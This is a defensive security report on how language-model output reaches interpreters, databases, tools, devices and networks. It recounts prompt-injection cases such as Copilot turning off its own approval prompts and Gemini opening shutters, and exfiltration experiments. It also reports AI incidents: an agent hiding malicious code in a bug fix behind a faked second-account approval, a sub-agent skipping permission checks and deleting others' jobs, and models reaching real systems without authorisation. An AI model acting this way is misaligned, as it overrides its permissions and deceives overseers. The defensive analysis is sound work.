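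A public report of the problem appeared on 30 January 2023, and two more followed in February. NVIDIA requested a catalogue entry at the end of March because LangChain had not yet dealt with the problem. NVIDIA lists version 0.0.141 as fixed. LangChain later removed the calculator from its core library, along with two other components in which NVIDIA had found flaws. One of those two passed model-written SQL to a database.

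Later versions of the calculator had another flaw of the same kind. They used numexpr, a library for numerical expressions, and Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr passed unchecked text to Python's evaluator. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the first fixed version. Numexpr also added a check on its input.

Safety's *PyPI* (2024) describes a similar mistake in LangChain's experimental package, where a component for symbolic mathematics passed text to a function that used Python's evaluator internally. Neither library looked like a code interpreter, so the consumer field of an inventory entry should name the function that finally interprets the text, even if it is several layers below the one the developer called.

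### Vanna.AI's charts

Vanna.AI is a library that answers questions about a database by having a model write SQL. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), by the security company JFrog, reports a problem in the library's charts that was more serious than the SQL misuse the company's researchers had expected to find.

After running a query, Vanna prompted the model for Python code to chart the results, then ran whatever code the model returned. The prompt included the user's question and the SQL query, so a user could influence the code through the question. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-5565*, charts were on by default. An inventory entry that said only "runs database queries" would have been accurate but would have omitted the Python execution, which was more powerful.

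Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a guide to making installations safer. JFrog mentions no change to the code. Like Slack's advice on link previews, the guide helps only the developers who read it. JFrog advises developers not to rely on instructions in the prompt, and recommends checking the model's output and running generated code in a *sandbox*, which limits the code's access to the rest of the system.

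### What later surveys found

Ma and colleagues tried to measure how common such flaws are. They collected 2,888 reported vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and looked for those that an attacker could exploit only through a language model's behaviour. They found 41:

| What happens to the model's text | Flaws |
|---|---|
| A program evaluates it as code or an expression | 20 |
| A database runs it as a query | 7 |
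| It selects or directs a tool | 7 |
| A renderer displays it unsafely | 4 |
| Software parses or dispatches it unsafely | 3 |

The mistake in the LangChain calculator was the most common kind in the collection, and just over half of the 41 were rated "critical" for severity. But the components came from a bug-bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, and Ma and colleagues left out cases with too little evidence. The table is therefore a useful guide to where to look, but it can't show how often each kind of flaw occurs in commercial products.

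*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found the same pattern in *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. A scanner flagged 848 skills (1.74% of those examined), and the researchers confirmed 315 in which input to the agent could reach a shell or code evaluator in an exploitable way. Some ran model-written code directly. More often, the skill's script built a shell command from values the agent had extracted from its input.

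The model sometimes removed harmful text by accident, for example when it converted a city's name to a standard form. An explicit instruction in the injected text prevented this, so accidental removal doesn't count as a safeguard.

### Formatting errors without an attacker

A parser can also fail without an attack. Programs often extract code from a model's Markdown by looking for *fences*, the lines of backticks that mark the start and end of a code block. A model may put its whole reply inside one fenced block and use fences of the same length for the examples inside it. The parser then mistakes the end of the first example for the end of the outer block and misreads everything after it.

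*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested how often this happens. It gave 4,179 prompts to nine models, varying whether the model had to wrap its reply in a fence and how many code examples went inside it. In the main part of the benchmark, 38.0% of valid replies had the right content but broken boundaries. Other tests of output format would have passed many of these replies, because they don't check where blocks begin and end.

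Lee and Kang then ran 19,128 replies through four renderers and three code extractors. The extraction figures below are for the most thorough extractor, which analysed the document's structure.

| Fences in the reply | Replies | Visibly corrupted on display | Code not recovered intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,449 | 12.1% | 1.0% (plain documents only) |
| The outer block closes too early | 1,735 | 93.7% | 100% |
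| A block never closes | 2,281 | About 67% | 84.0% |
| Fences balance, but the outer one is too short | 6,663 | About 94% | 99.8% |

The four renderers differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so switching to a more forgiving one would not have helped. The two simpler extractors failed on almost every reply with broken fences.

These figures show what happens after a mistake, but the benchmark makes mistakes much more likely than normal use does. When Lee and Kang gave 248 real requests from public chat logs to 16 models, only 1.97% of replies had broken boundaries. The rate was 17.5% when a model wrapped its reply in a fence without being asked, and 0.77% otherwise. Lee and Kang had selected requests for Markdown documents likely to contain code, so even this sample was not typical.

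Newer models make the mistake less often, mainly because they wrap fewer replies in an outer fence. The main test also included seven newer models, some current in July 2026. When the prompt required an outer fence, six of them failed at least 96% of the time, while the seventh, Claude Sonnet 5, failed 34.7% of the time.

In one case from the chat logs, a user wanted a four-slide presentation as a Markdown file. Claude Opus 4.5's reply looked plausible on screen, but the extractor recovered only about half of the presentation and cut off the second slide in the middle of an example.

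A program that runs the extracted text could do more damage than a lost slide. Suppose the furniture shop's script runner receives a script that empties a price table and then fills in new prices. If the extractor cuts the script off between those steps, the table stays empty. Engineers should therefore test each parser with incomplete and badly formatted text as well as hostile text.

The choice of format makes a large difference. All 16 models produced valid JSON, a notation for structured data, in every test of that format. JSON uses different characters to open and close a group. The models had trouble with fences and with Python's triple quotation marks, which use the same characters for both. These results are a good reason to request structured data when a program will read the reply, although valid JSON can still contain errors such as a wrong price.

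### Four defences

*Parameterised queries* send the instruction and the data to the database separately. At the furniture shop, a developer would write a query that finds tickets by name, with a placeholder for the name. The database receives "O'Brien" as the value for that placeholder, so the apostrophe can't end the string early.

Separating the values from the query works well when the developer writes the query and the model supplies only the values. If the model writes the entire query, it can still choose the wrong operation. NVIDIA recommends running each call with the lowest permissions held by anyone whose text contributed to the prompt. Under that rule, once the shop's assistant had read a stranger's web page, its next query could do only what the stranger was allowed to do. That would be very safe, but it would stop the assistant from looking up a customer's ticket after checking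 a delivery page. A read-only account limited to the tables the assistant needs is a more practical minimum.

A *strict schema* lists the fields that a piece of structured data may contain and the values each field may have. The shop's schema for a refund request might require an order number and a positive amount no higher than £200, and reject anything else, such as an extra field called "discount". Refunds of £9 and £90 would both pass, however, so the shop still needs to compare the request with the order to check how much the customer is owed.

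*Context-specific encoding* rewrites characters that have a special meaning to the program that reads them. For example, if a supplier is called Smith & Sons, the software should write the ampersand as `&amp;` in HTML so that the browser displays it as ordinary text. In a value within a web address, it should write `%26`, because a plain ampersand can mark the start of another value. Encoding for the wrong place may give no protection, so the software should encode the text when it knows where the text is going.

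*Refusing malformed input* means returning an error when text doesn't fit the expected format. If a request to order chairs gives the quantity as "two or three", the ordering program should refuse it and let the harness ask the model for a single number. Many programs try to repair bad input instead, which is convenient when the repair is obvious, but a program that guesses "three" fills in a quantity that the request left open. Refusing requires an extra exchange with the model, which seems worthwhile for any consumer that changes records or runs code.

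### When the check and the consumer disagree

A check can fail if it reads text differently from the program it protects. Suppose a check permits furniture deliveries only in May and receives the date 04/05/2026. If the check puts the day first, it reads the date as 4 May and approves the request. A booking program that puts the month first would then book 5 April, even though both programs followed their own rules correctly. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's filter similarly failed to recognise some ways of writing links that the renderer accepted.

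The order in which programs handle the text can cause the same problem. In a study of agent skills, a test of one skill with a live agent showed that the agent's shell interpreted part of the text before any of the skill's code ran, so a check inside the skill would have been too late.

Checking what a query would do can work better than checking its wording, as in a flaw that Ma and colleagues describe in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data. LlamaIndex ran model-written SQL in the SQLite database program, and a malicious query could create files. An AI agent tried to fix the flaw by blocking dangerous keywords, but this also rejected harmless queries that used a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's own permission system to refuse the dangerous operation, however the query was worded.

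The failed repair was fairly typical. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair software and model, which on average fixed only 25.8% of the flaws that depended on a language model. Many of the failed patches left part of the flaw open, and others broke normal functions. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so newer ones may do better. A team that lets an AI agent repair one of these flaws should test the patch with both hostile and ordinary text.

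If the consumer has no permission system of its own, software can parse the text once, check the result, and pass on that result instead of the original text. In the delivery example, the check would convert the date to a day, month and year and pass those three values to the booking program. If two parsers are unavoidable, the inventory entry should record the versions of both.

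## Tools that run without approval and files that take effect later

A well-formed tool call can still do something nobody wanted. Once the parser has picked out the call, the harness either runs it or asks a person first. Under *auto-run*, the harness runs tool calls without asking about each one. Most programming agents let users choose how much to auto-run, so the same agent can need different inventory entries for different users.

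### Four approval settings

Current agents offer versions of four settings:

- *Ask every time.* The harness shows the user each tool call and waits for an answer.
- *Allow listed commands.* The harness runs anything on an allowlist and asks about the rest.
- *Let a classifier decide.* A separate program, often another language model, judges each call, and the harness runs the ones it considers safe.
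- *Run everything.* The harness never asks. Programmers call this "YOLO mode", and the option for it in Claude Code is named "dangerously-skip-permissions".

Asking for approval every time works only if the user pays attention, and Doshi and colleagues warned that people get used to confirmation requests. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they approve by habit, because most of a programming agent's requests are probably fine and a careful reviewer might approve just as many. A better test would plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and measure how often users refuse them.

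Experienced users are also more likely to let an agent act without approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, though, so they may have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. Watching can catch an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but it doesn't help with a network request, which finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

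Even an attentive user can judge only what the approval prompt shows. If the agent asks to run a script, the prompt may give the script's name but not its contents. Many agents also offer a "don't ask again" button, and users who click it gradually build an allowlist out of hurried decisions.

An allowlist depends on its author knowing what each command can do. A classifier can judge a command in context, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic tested the one in Claude Code on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. The sample is small, but it shows that the classifier can't be the only safeguard against a serious effect.

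If the harness runs every tool call without approval, the remaining limits are outside it, such as a sandbox or the permissions of the agent's account. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with the agent's access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Approval prompts make a failure less likely, while limits on accounts, files and network traffic reduce the damage, even after somebody approves an action by mistake.

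### Permitted actions that did more than expected

In 2025, Rehberger reported two flaws, both now fixed, that let an agent get around an approval setting by using something the setting allowed.

One such flaw was in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, in the VS Code editor (CVE-2025-53773). Copilot asked before running commands, but it could change files in the user's project without asking. One of those files held the editor's settings for the project, including whether Copilot had to ask before running commands. A prompt injection could therefore get Copilot to turn off its approval prompts and then run commands on the user's computer. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

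"Edits project files" would have been an accurate inventory entry, but most people would have ranked it well below "runs commands", even though editing that one file let the agent run commands. This is a real example of what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities, where a system uses one affordance to obtain another. Engineers should therefore find out where each approval setting is stored and whether the agent can write there. The safest arrangement is to keep the settings where the agent's account can't change them. If that isn't practical, the harness should always ask for approval before the agent changes them, whatever the user has chosen for other files.

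The other flaw was in Claude Code (CVE-2025-55284), which had a built-in list of commands treated as safe to run without approval. Some were tools for diagnosing network problems. These tools look up the names of websites, so they can leak data the same way as the flaw in Apple's Terminal. After a prompt injection, Claude Code could read a confidential file and send out its contents without asking the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4, in June 2025. The public advisory attributed the flaw to an overly broad allowlist.

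The people who wrote the list presumably considered whether each command could damage the user's computer. Diagnostic commands look safe by that test because they can't do much damage. An inventory separately covers what data can leave, and considering that might well have led them to notice the problem. The flaw also depended on the agent being able to both read files and make network lookups without approval. Reading a file is fairly harmless if nothing can be sent out, and a network lookup is harmless if the agent has read nothing private, so engineers need to consider an allowlist as a whole as well as command by command.

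### Testing whether tools keep to their descriptions

Agents also use tools written by outsiders, and a user who allows one is mostly trusting its name and description. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, tested whether the code behind such tools matches the description. ToFu is a *fuzzer*, a program that tries large numbers of generated inputs on other software to find ones it mishandles. Most fuzzers look for crashes, so they would miss a tool that is described as reading files only in one folder but will read them anywhere, because the tool finishes normally.

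ToFu tests each tool in four steps:

1. It collects the description and the list of arguments that the tool supplies to language models.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, uses these to choose suitable checks from a fixed collection of 74. A file path, for example, calls for a check that the tool stays inside its permitted folder, and a web address calls for a check on the destination.
3. The same model writes about 11 starting inputs. The fuzzer then varies them for 60 seconds, always keeping to the format that the tool declares, so that the tool doesn't reject them before its main code runs.
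4. Fixed rules decide whether the tool misbehaved. For tools written in Python, ToFu records which files the tool opens, which servers it contacts and which commands it runs. For others, it relies mainly on whether the tool accepted an input that it should have refused.

Ananto and colleagues started with a catalogue of 13,875 records of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol, and narrowed it to 273 open-source servers with at least one tool that ran successfully in their laboratory. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs in these servers. After checking by hand, the researchers discarded 103 as harmless and 152 as duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers. These bugs affected 343 tools, because several tools can share the same faulty code.

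| What the tool does wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Returns hostile text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Reaches files outside its permitted folder | 64 |
| Lets its input forge or corrupt log entries | 58 |
| Contacts servers that it should refuse to contact | 7 |
| Sends out data that it should keep private | 5 |
| Runs operating-system commands hidden in its input | 3 |
| Leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

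The file-access bugs matter most for approval. Someone who allows a tool because it "reads notes in this folder" may have allowed it to read every file that the account can open. About two-thirds of the bugs are in returned text and log entries. These usually do harm only when another program or person uses the result, such as a chat window that displays it or an engineer who trusts the log. How serious they are depends on the rest of the system, so testing one tool can't reveal it.

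The 273 servers contained 3,405 tools, but only about 1,500 ran in each full repeat of the test, so the results don't show that nine-tenths of the tools are safe. Many of the others needed an account or another service that the laboratory didn't have. Three full runs produced 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 of these appeared in all three. Finding nothing in a minute of fuzzing is therefore fairly weak evidence that a particular tool is safe.

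ToFu supplies the arguments itself, so its results show what a tool would do with a bad argument but not how often a model would write one. Ananto and colleagues argue that each tool should check its own arguments anyway, instead of relying on the model or the harness to have done so. In six widely used agent frameworks, they found that if a model repeated text supplied by someone else, the framework could treat the repeated text as a genuine tool call.

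A bug count also leaves out tools that are dangerous by design. One of the servers has a tool that runs scripts to control a Mac. When the tool ran a script that read a system file, a rival scanner counted it as an exploit. ToFu called the same tool successfully more than 2,000 times and raised no alert, because running scripts is the tool's purpose. This isn't a bug, but the tool is still among the most powerful consumers an inventory can list. Putting it on an allowlist is close to choosing "run everything".

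Four servers affected the test machine during fuzzing. One deleted files outside its workspace, another followed a path out of its permitted folder, a third closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and the fourth started new processes without limit. Anyone repeating the test should do it in a sandbox.

### Text that acts later

Approval settings apply when the agent makes a tool call. Some calls are harmless at that point because they only store text, but another program acts on the text hours or months later. That program often has permissions the agent never had.

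| What the model writes | What sets it off | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| A build script, which turns source code into a finished program | The next build | The programmer's or the build server's |
| A scheduled job | The clock | Those of the account that runs the schedule |
| A saved memory | A later conversation that draws on it | Those of the assistant in that conversation |
| A message to another agent | The other agent reads it | The other agent's |
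| A published software package | Somebody installs or updates it | Those of the person or program installing it |

Suppose the furniture shop lets its assistant save files in a shared folder, and a nightly job imports any price list it finds there. The assistant has no permission to change prices, and a test of its tools would confirm this. But if it saves a file that the job treats as a price list, the job will change the prices overnight using its own permissions. A person approving the assistant's step would have seen only a request to save a file.

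Programming agents commonly edit build scripts, which may run before anyone has reviewed them because builds often start automatically when code changes. A developer who lets an agent edit code freely may assume that nothing runs without review. The build server may also hold the passwords needed to release software to customers. The inventory should therefore have separate entries for the edit and the build, each with its own trigger and permissions. It also matters which version of the script a reviewer saw, since an agent could change it after a person approves it and before the build server runs it.

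A delay gives people a chance to remove the text before it takes effect, but only if they know it is there. Engineers can find scheduled jobs by listing everything on the schedule. A harmful saved memory is harder to spot, because a sentence such as "this supplier's invoices don't need checking" may look harmless until a later conversation concerns an invoice. Messages between agents leave very little time for removal, since the second agent may act within seconds. Its harness may also treat the message as an instruction from a colleague when the text came from a stranger's web page.

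Published packages reach the widest set of consumers. A package is a bundle of code that other programmers can install from a public registry, and many systems install packages automatically. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a case from Anthropic's own testing. A Claude model under evaluation published a package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and 15 outside systems downloaded it during normal operation. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the code, which sent out the company's credentials.

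The model hadn't contacted any of the 15 systems and didn't know about them. Lowenstein Sandler point out that this case therefore differs from one in which an agent breaks into systems it can reach, where the usual response is to control the agent's credentials and monitor its network traffic. A record of the agent's traffic here could have shown an upload to a well-known site used by millions of programmers, but not the 15 downloads that followed.

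Anthropic says that in the incidents it reviewed, the models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that it adds to generally released models. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often a released model would do this. But once the package was public, the delayed effect depended on the registry and the scanner, not on the model.

No inventory can list everyone who might install a public package, so the entry can only read "anyone who installs it". Under reversibility, it should record that withdrawing the package doesn't undo the installations. Few assistants need to publish anything, so blocking uploads to public registries would usually cause little disruption. If an agent does need to publish, a person should approve the finished package.

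That person has to be independent of the agent, which can be hard to verify. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security findings in an Anthropic document, summarises tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in late July on models with their usual safeguards removed. Ten of the 122 runs of one challenge led to unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet. In the most serious, an agent proposed a change to an open-source project that hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. Maintainers who count approvals without checking who gave them could have accepted it, and the hidden code would have reached users at the next release.

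### The agents that deleted other people's jobs

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which that commentary discusses, covers the company's models and safety practices up to July 2026. One of the failures it discloses involved both a disabled approval setting and old text that took effect later.

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a *cluster*, a group of linked computers, that held very sensitive resources. The task involved starting sub-agents. Instructions left over from earlier use caused the main agent to start them with the option that skips all permission checks. The company's automated monitoring didn't cover this employee's use of AI or the sub-agents. One sub-agent deleted a large number of computing jobs that were queued or running on the cluster.

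Anthropic found out about the agents because people noticed the missing jobs. It believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company acknowledges that it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. A mistake does seem the most likely explanation, since deleting other people's work in bulk is likely to be noticed. But without a monitoring record, a deliberate act that did less visible damage would have stayed hidden.

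Whoever wrote the old instructions must have had a reason, perhaps that the agents then worked on a machine where they could do little harm. According to the commentary, nobody had revisited the instructions since. A saved instruction to skip permission checks belongs in an inventory for the same reason a build script does, because it is stored text that changes what happens when a program reads it later. The entry's date would at least have shown how long ago someone last reviewed it.

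The case also shows that an agent's approval setting doesn't necessarily carry over to the agents it starts. An entry for "starts another agent" should therefore record the new agent's approval setting, account and logging. A sensible default is to give a sub-agent no more freedom than the agent that started it, and to enforce this limit with software that runs outside both agents.

An approval prompt might have saved the jobs, but if the sub-agent described them as its own, a busy person could easily have approved the deletion. An account that can delete only the jobs it created would have been a more dependable guard, because the mistaken deletion would have failed with an error message.

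Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. But its monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees, or all use of the clusters with very sensitive resources, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Both measures are relevant to the episode, although the company presented them as part of a broader effort.

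### Connected devices

A tool call can also control physical devices. Google's Gemini assistant can operate lights, heating and other devices through Google Home. It can read a user's calendar, and outsiders can add text to it by sending an invitation, so the calendar is a source and the devices are sinks.

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in calendar invitations and other shared content. Gemini read the instructions when the user later asked an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week. In a real apartment, the researchers got Gemini to turn off lights, open window shutters and switch on a boiler this way. The 14 kinds of attack they demonstrated also included starting a video call, leaking information from email and planting false statements in Gemini's long-term memory.

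Some of these attacks involved two delays. The invitation could sit in the calendar for days before Gemini read it, and the hidden instructions could then make Gemini wait for the user's next ordinary message before it operated the device. The second delay got around a safeguard that checked for device commands in the same turn as untrusted text. A user at home would also have found it hard to work out why the shutters opened after they said "thank you".

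Nassi and colleagues rated each threat by how practical it was and how much harm it could do, and placed 73% of them in the high or critical range. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, several months before publishing. Google added confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for prompt injection. With these defences in place, the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium. Google told *Wired* that no criminals had used the attacks.

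The demonstrations are strong evidence that the pathway existed, because the devices moved. The ratings are much weaker evidence because they are judgements of likelihood and harm, not measured success rates. A request to confirm that the shutters should open is easier to understand than most approval prompts, though users could still start approving it out of habit.

An inventory entry for a device should describe the physical effect as well as the command. Readers learn little from "sets boiler state" about who could get hurt. The entry should also note that reversibility depends on circumstances. Anyone at home can close a shutter, but it may stay open all day if the house is empty. Engineers can set limits in the device itself, such as a maximum water temperature, which apply whether the command came from the owner, a stranger's invitation or a mistake by the model. For locks, heaters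 and anything else that could injure someone or let a stranger in, a button on the device is a better confirmation than a spoken "yes", because the model's text can't press it.

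## Checking the inventory against the running system

An inventory based on design documents can miss pathways that exist in the running system. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of the environments it used to test its models' hacking skills had a working internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environments. The prompt stated incorrectly that the model had no internet access, and neither company knew about the error. An inventory based on either company's documents would have left out requests to the internet.

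Documents can also state a rule more simply than the software applies it. Willison's summary of the rule for Claude's fetch tool, for example, left out the links on pages the tool had already opened. The name of a setting can mislead too. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrated that private data could get out under one Claude feature's default network setting, even though its name, "Package managers only", suggested that it permitted little besides code downloads. It also warned that other sites on the permitted list might have similar problems.

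The furniture shop's link preview is missing from the documents because it results from connecting two products, and each product's makers describe only their own. To find pathways like these, engineers can analyse the system's code, watch its network traffic and search its old logs.

### Following data through the code

*Static analysis* examines a program's code without running it. The most useful kind for an inventory is *taint analysis*, which marks data from untrusted sources as "tainted" and tracks it from one function to the next. If tainted data can reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs shell commands, the analysis reports a possible flaw. It tracks data through a function by determining which inputs affect the output, normally from the function's code.

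A call to a language model breaks the trace, because the code doesn't show how the values inserted into the prompt affect the text that comes back. For example, a model translating a customer's message will return most of the message in another language, but a model checking whether the message is a complaint will return only "yes" or "no".

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the established analysis tools CodeQL and Semgrep never treat a model's reply as a source of tainted data, so they miss any data flow that passes through a model. Treating every reply as tainted would fix this, but it produces many false alarms.

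Xu and colleagues write a model call as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

where T is the prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the values that the program inserts into it, M is the model and o is the output. Their method, PRISM, gives each inserted value one or more of 25 labels. The labels are based on how much of the value survives in the output and what form the output takes. There are five levels of survival, illustrated here with the furniture shop:

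| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact words | The reply repeats the customer's order number |
| The meaning | The reply rewords the customer's question |
| The main points | The model reduces a long complaint to two sentences |
| A single judgement | The model rates a review as 4 out of 5 |
| Nothing | The model ignores a line about opening hours |

The model's output can be ordinary language, structured data such as JSON, or executable text such as code or a command. The form matters because a sentence that mentions deleting a file is usually harmless, while a command to delete it may not be.

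Four of the labels mean that the value had no effect on the output, because the model ignored it, lacked the necessary information, lacked the necessary ability, or refused. If N is the set of these four labels and L(p) is the set of labels given to a value p, then

reach(p) ⇔ L(p) ⊈ N

A value reaches the output unless all its labels are in N. The reply is tainted if any tainted value reaches it. Ordinary analysis can then resume and follow the reply through the rest of the code.

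To develop and test the labels, Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 pairs of an inserted value and the resulting output. An AI agent found the model calls in Python programs published on GitHub, filled in plausible values and ran the prompts. Three models from different companies then labelled every pair, and the researchers kept the labels that at least two models assigned. The inserted value had no effect in only 7.0% of pairs.

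The accuracy test used 353 pairs of an inserted value and a dangerous function, from 62 files. For 110 of these pairs, three reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the value could influence what reached the function. The table gives *precision* (P), the share of warnings that were correct; *recall* (R), the share of real flows that the method found; and F1, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

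| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that every value gets through | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a language model about the whole route (best of four models) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four models) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

These percentages imply that PRISM found 103 of the 110 real flows and raised about 39 false alarms. The paper's error analysis instead lists 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms. Those counts match none of the four PRISM results, so PRISM's exact accuracy is somewhat uncertain.

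The labels' contribution is also unclear. They can only rule flows out, so they can't explain why PRISM found more real flows than a model that considered the whole route. That improvement probably comes from asking the model only whether the reply can reach the dangerous function, but the comparison doesn't test this narrower question without the labels.

An inventory mainly requires an answer to the narrower question, because its pathways begin with the model's text. Xu and colleagues mention another tool, TaintP2X, that treats model output as tainted and follows it to dangerous functions. If a team distrusts the model itself, it needs only this half of the analysis, since every reply is then untrustworthy regardless of the prompt.

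Xu and colleagues also traced backwards from model calls to the code that supplied the prompts, which helps with the inventory's field for what data can leave. They used the labels to discard code that had no influence on the output. Across 295 files, this removed an average of only 1.1% of the code, mostly because 263 of the files had no value that the model consistently ignored. Engineers can therefore save time by assuming that anything in the prompt could appear in the reply.

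A label describes how a model treated one plausible value, and an attacker may supply a very different one. The label may also become wrong when the model changes. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce prompt-injection flaws that the developers of OpenClaw, the AI agent, had already fixed. Only six worked in the old code with the two models they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they attribute the other failures to the models' safety training. PRISM flagged all six flaws and raised no alarm about the fixed versions, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. The other flaws might still work in the old code with a less cautious model, so relying on the model as a safeguard is risky.

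Static analysis covers only the code that the team gives it. It could find a shell command in the furniture shop's own software, but it wouldn't find Slack's preview server.

### Watching the network

Network traffic is the most direct evidence that data can leave a system. Lan and colleagues measured leaks this way in *Silent Egress*, the experiment in which a small model followed instructions planted in web pages. They ran their own server to collect the data and counted an attack as successful only if a request reached that server.

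The 480 runs covered 16 combinations of conditions, with 30 runs of each. The instructions were planted in the page's title, description, body or link text. The model received the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions told it to send the data either in one request or in several pieces.

The model contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when the instructions asked for a single request. It did so in 185 of 240 runs when they asked for several pieces, probably because the longer instructions were harder for a small model to follow. The single-request attacks worked at least 96.7% of the time no matter where on the page the instructions appeared.

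In 95% of the successful attacks, the visible reply gave no sign of the leak. The model sent the data through a tool call in the middle of the task and then wrote the summary the user had asked for. A safety check that read only the summary could therefore have caught at most about 21 of the 423 leaks.

A check on outgoing requests can also fail if it looks for a particular secret. The first request contained recognisable private data in only 63 of the 185 runs where the model contacted the server with data in pieces. These figures need some caution because the paper reports a lower leak rate for the first three requests than for the first request alone, which is impossible under its own definition. Recording every destination is safer, because a request to an unfamiliar server is suspicious even if its contents look meaningless.

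Lan and colleagues' agent had no ordinary reason to contact the collecting server, so any request to it was a clear sign of an attack. A company's real traffic is much harder to interpret, but engineers can get a similarly clear signal by setting up a server that nothing else uses and putting its address in a harmless test reply. If they use a different address for each surface, they can see in the server's log which surfaces cause requests.

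What engineers find depends on where they monitor traffic. The furniture shop has six consumers that can send data outside without anyone acting. If the engineers monitored only the shop's own network, they would see requests from the page-fetch tool and the script runner. They would miss the other four because those requests come from outside that network, from customers' browsers, phones and mail programs and from the chat provider's server. The monitoring would seem to confirm that only the declared tools can send data out. A test server could receive requests from all six.

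Lan and colleagues measured only web requests and acknowledge that they didn't examine other routes, such as lookups of website names. This gap matters because the flaws in Apple's Terminal and in Claude Code's list of safe commands both let data leak through such lookups. A test server should log lookups of its name as well as requests for its pages.

Blocking traffic by default can also reveal missing entries. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone permits it. If an unlisted consumer tries to connect out, the network will refuse the connection, and somebody may complain about a broken feature. On an open network, the request would succeed.

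Network observation can miss a pathway that the test doesn't trigger, such as a job that runs once a month. It also can't detect a refund that staff should not have paid or a false sentence saved in the assistant's notes, because neither involves a request to an outside server.

### Searching old logs

Logs can show what a system did when nobody was testing for pathways. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

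By the day after it started its review, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It reached two of the three organisations before publishing its findings on 30 July. Neither had noticed anything, so without the logs the incidents might have stayed unknown.

The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, although it had looked thorough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant material, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic found the missing runs in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January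 2026, whereas the earliest of the first three dated from April.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included sub-agent logs and transcripts from training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

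The figure of 141,006 measured how much Anthropic had searched but not how much it had left out. To choose the right runs, the company had to know which environments were connected to the internet, and a mistake about that had led to the incidents. Engineers would repeat this error if they searched their logs only for consumers already in the inventory. The larger search was better designed because it looked for traces of internet access in the transcripts, so it depended less on what people believed about the environments.

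The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful test because missing any of them would have shown that the search was inadequate. But all four came from environments built by the same partner, so the test is weaker evidence that the search would find a different kind of incident.

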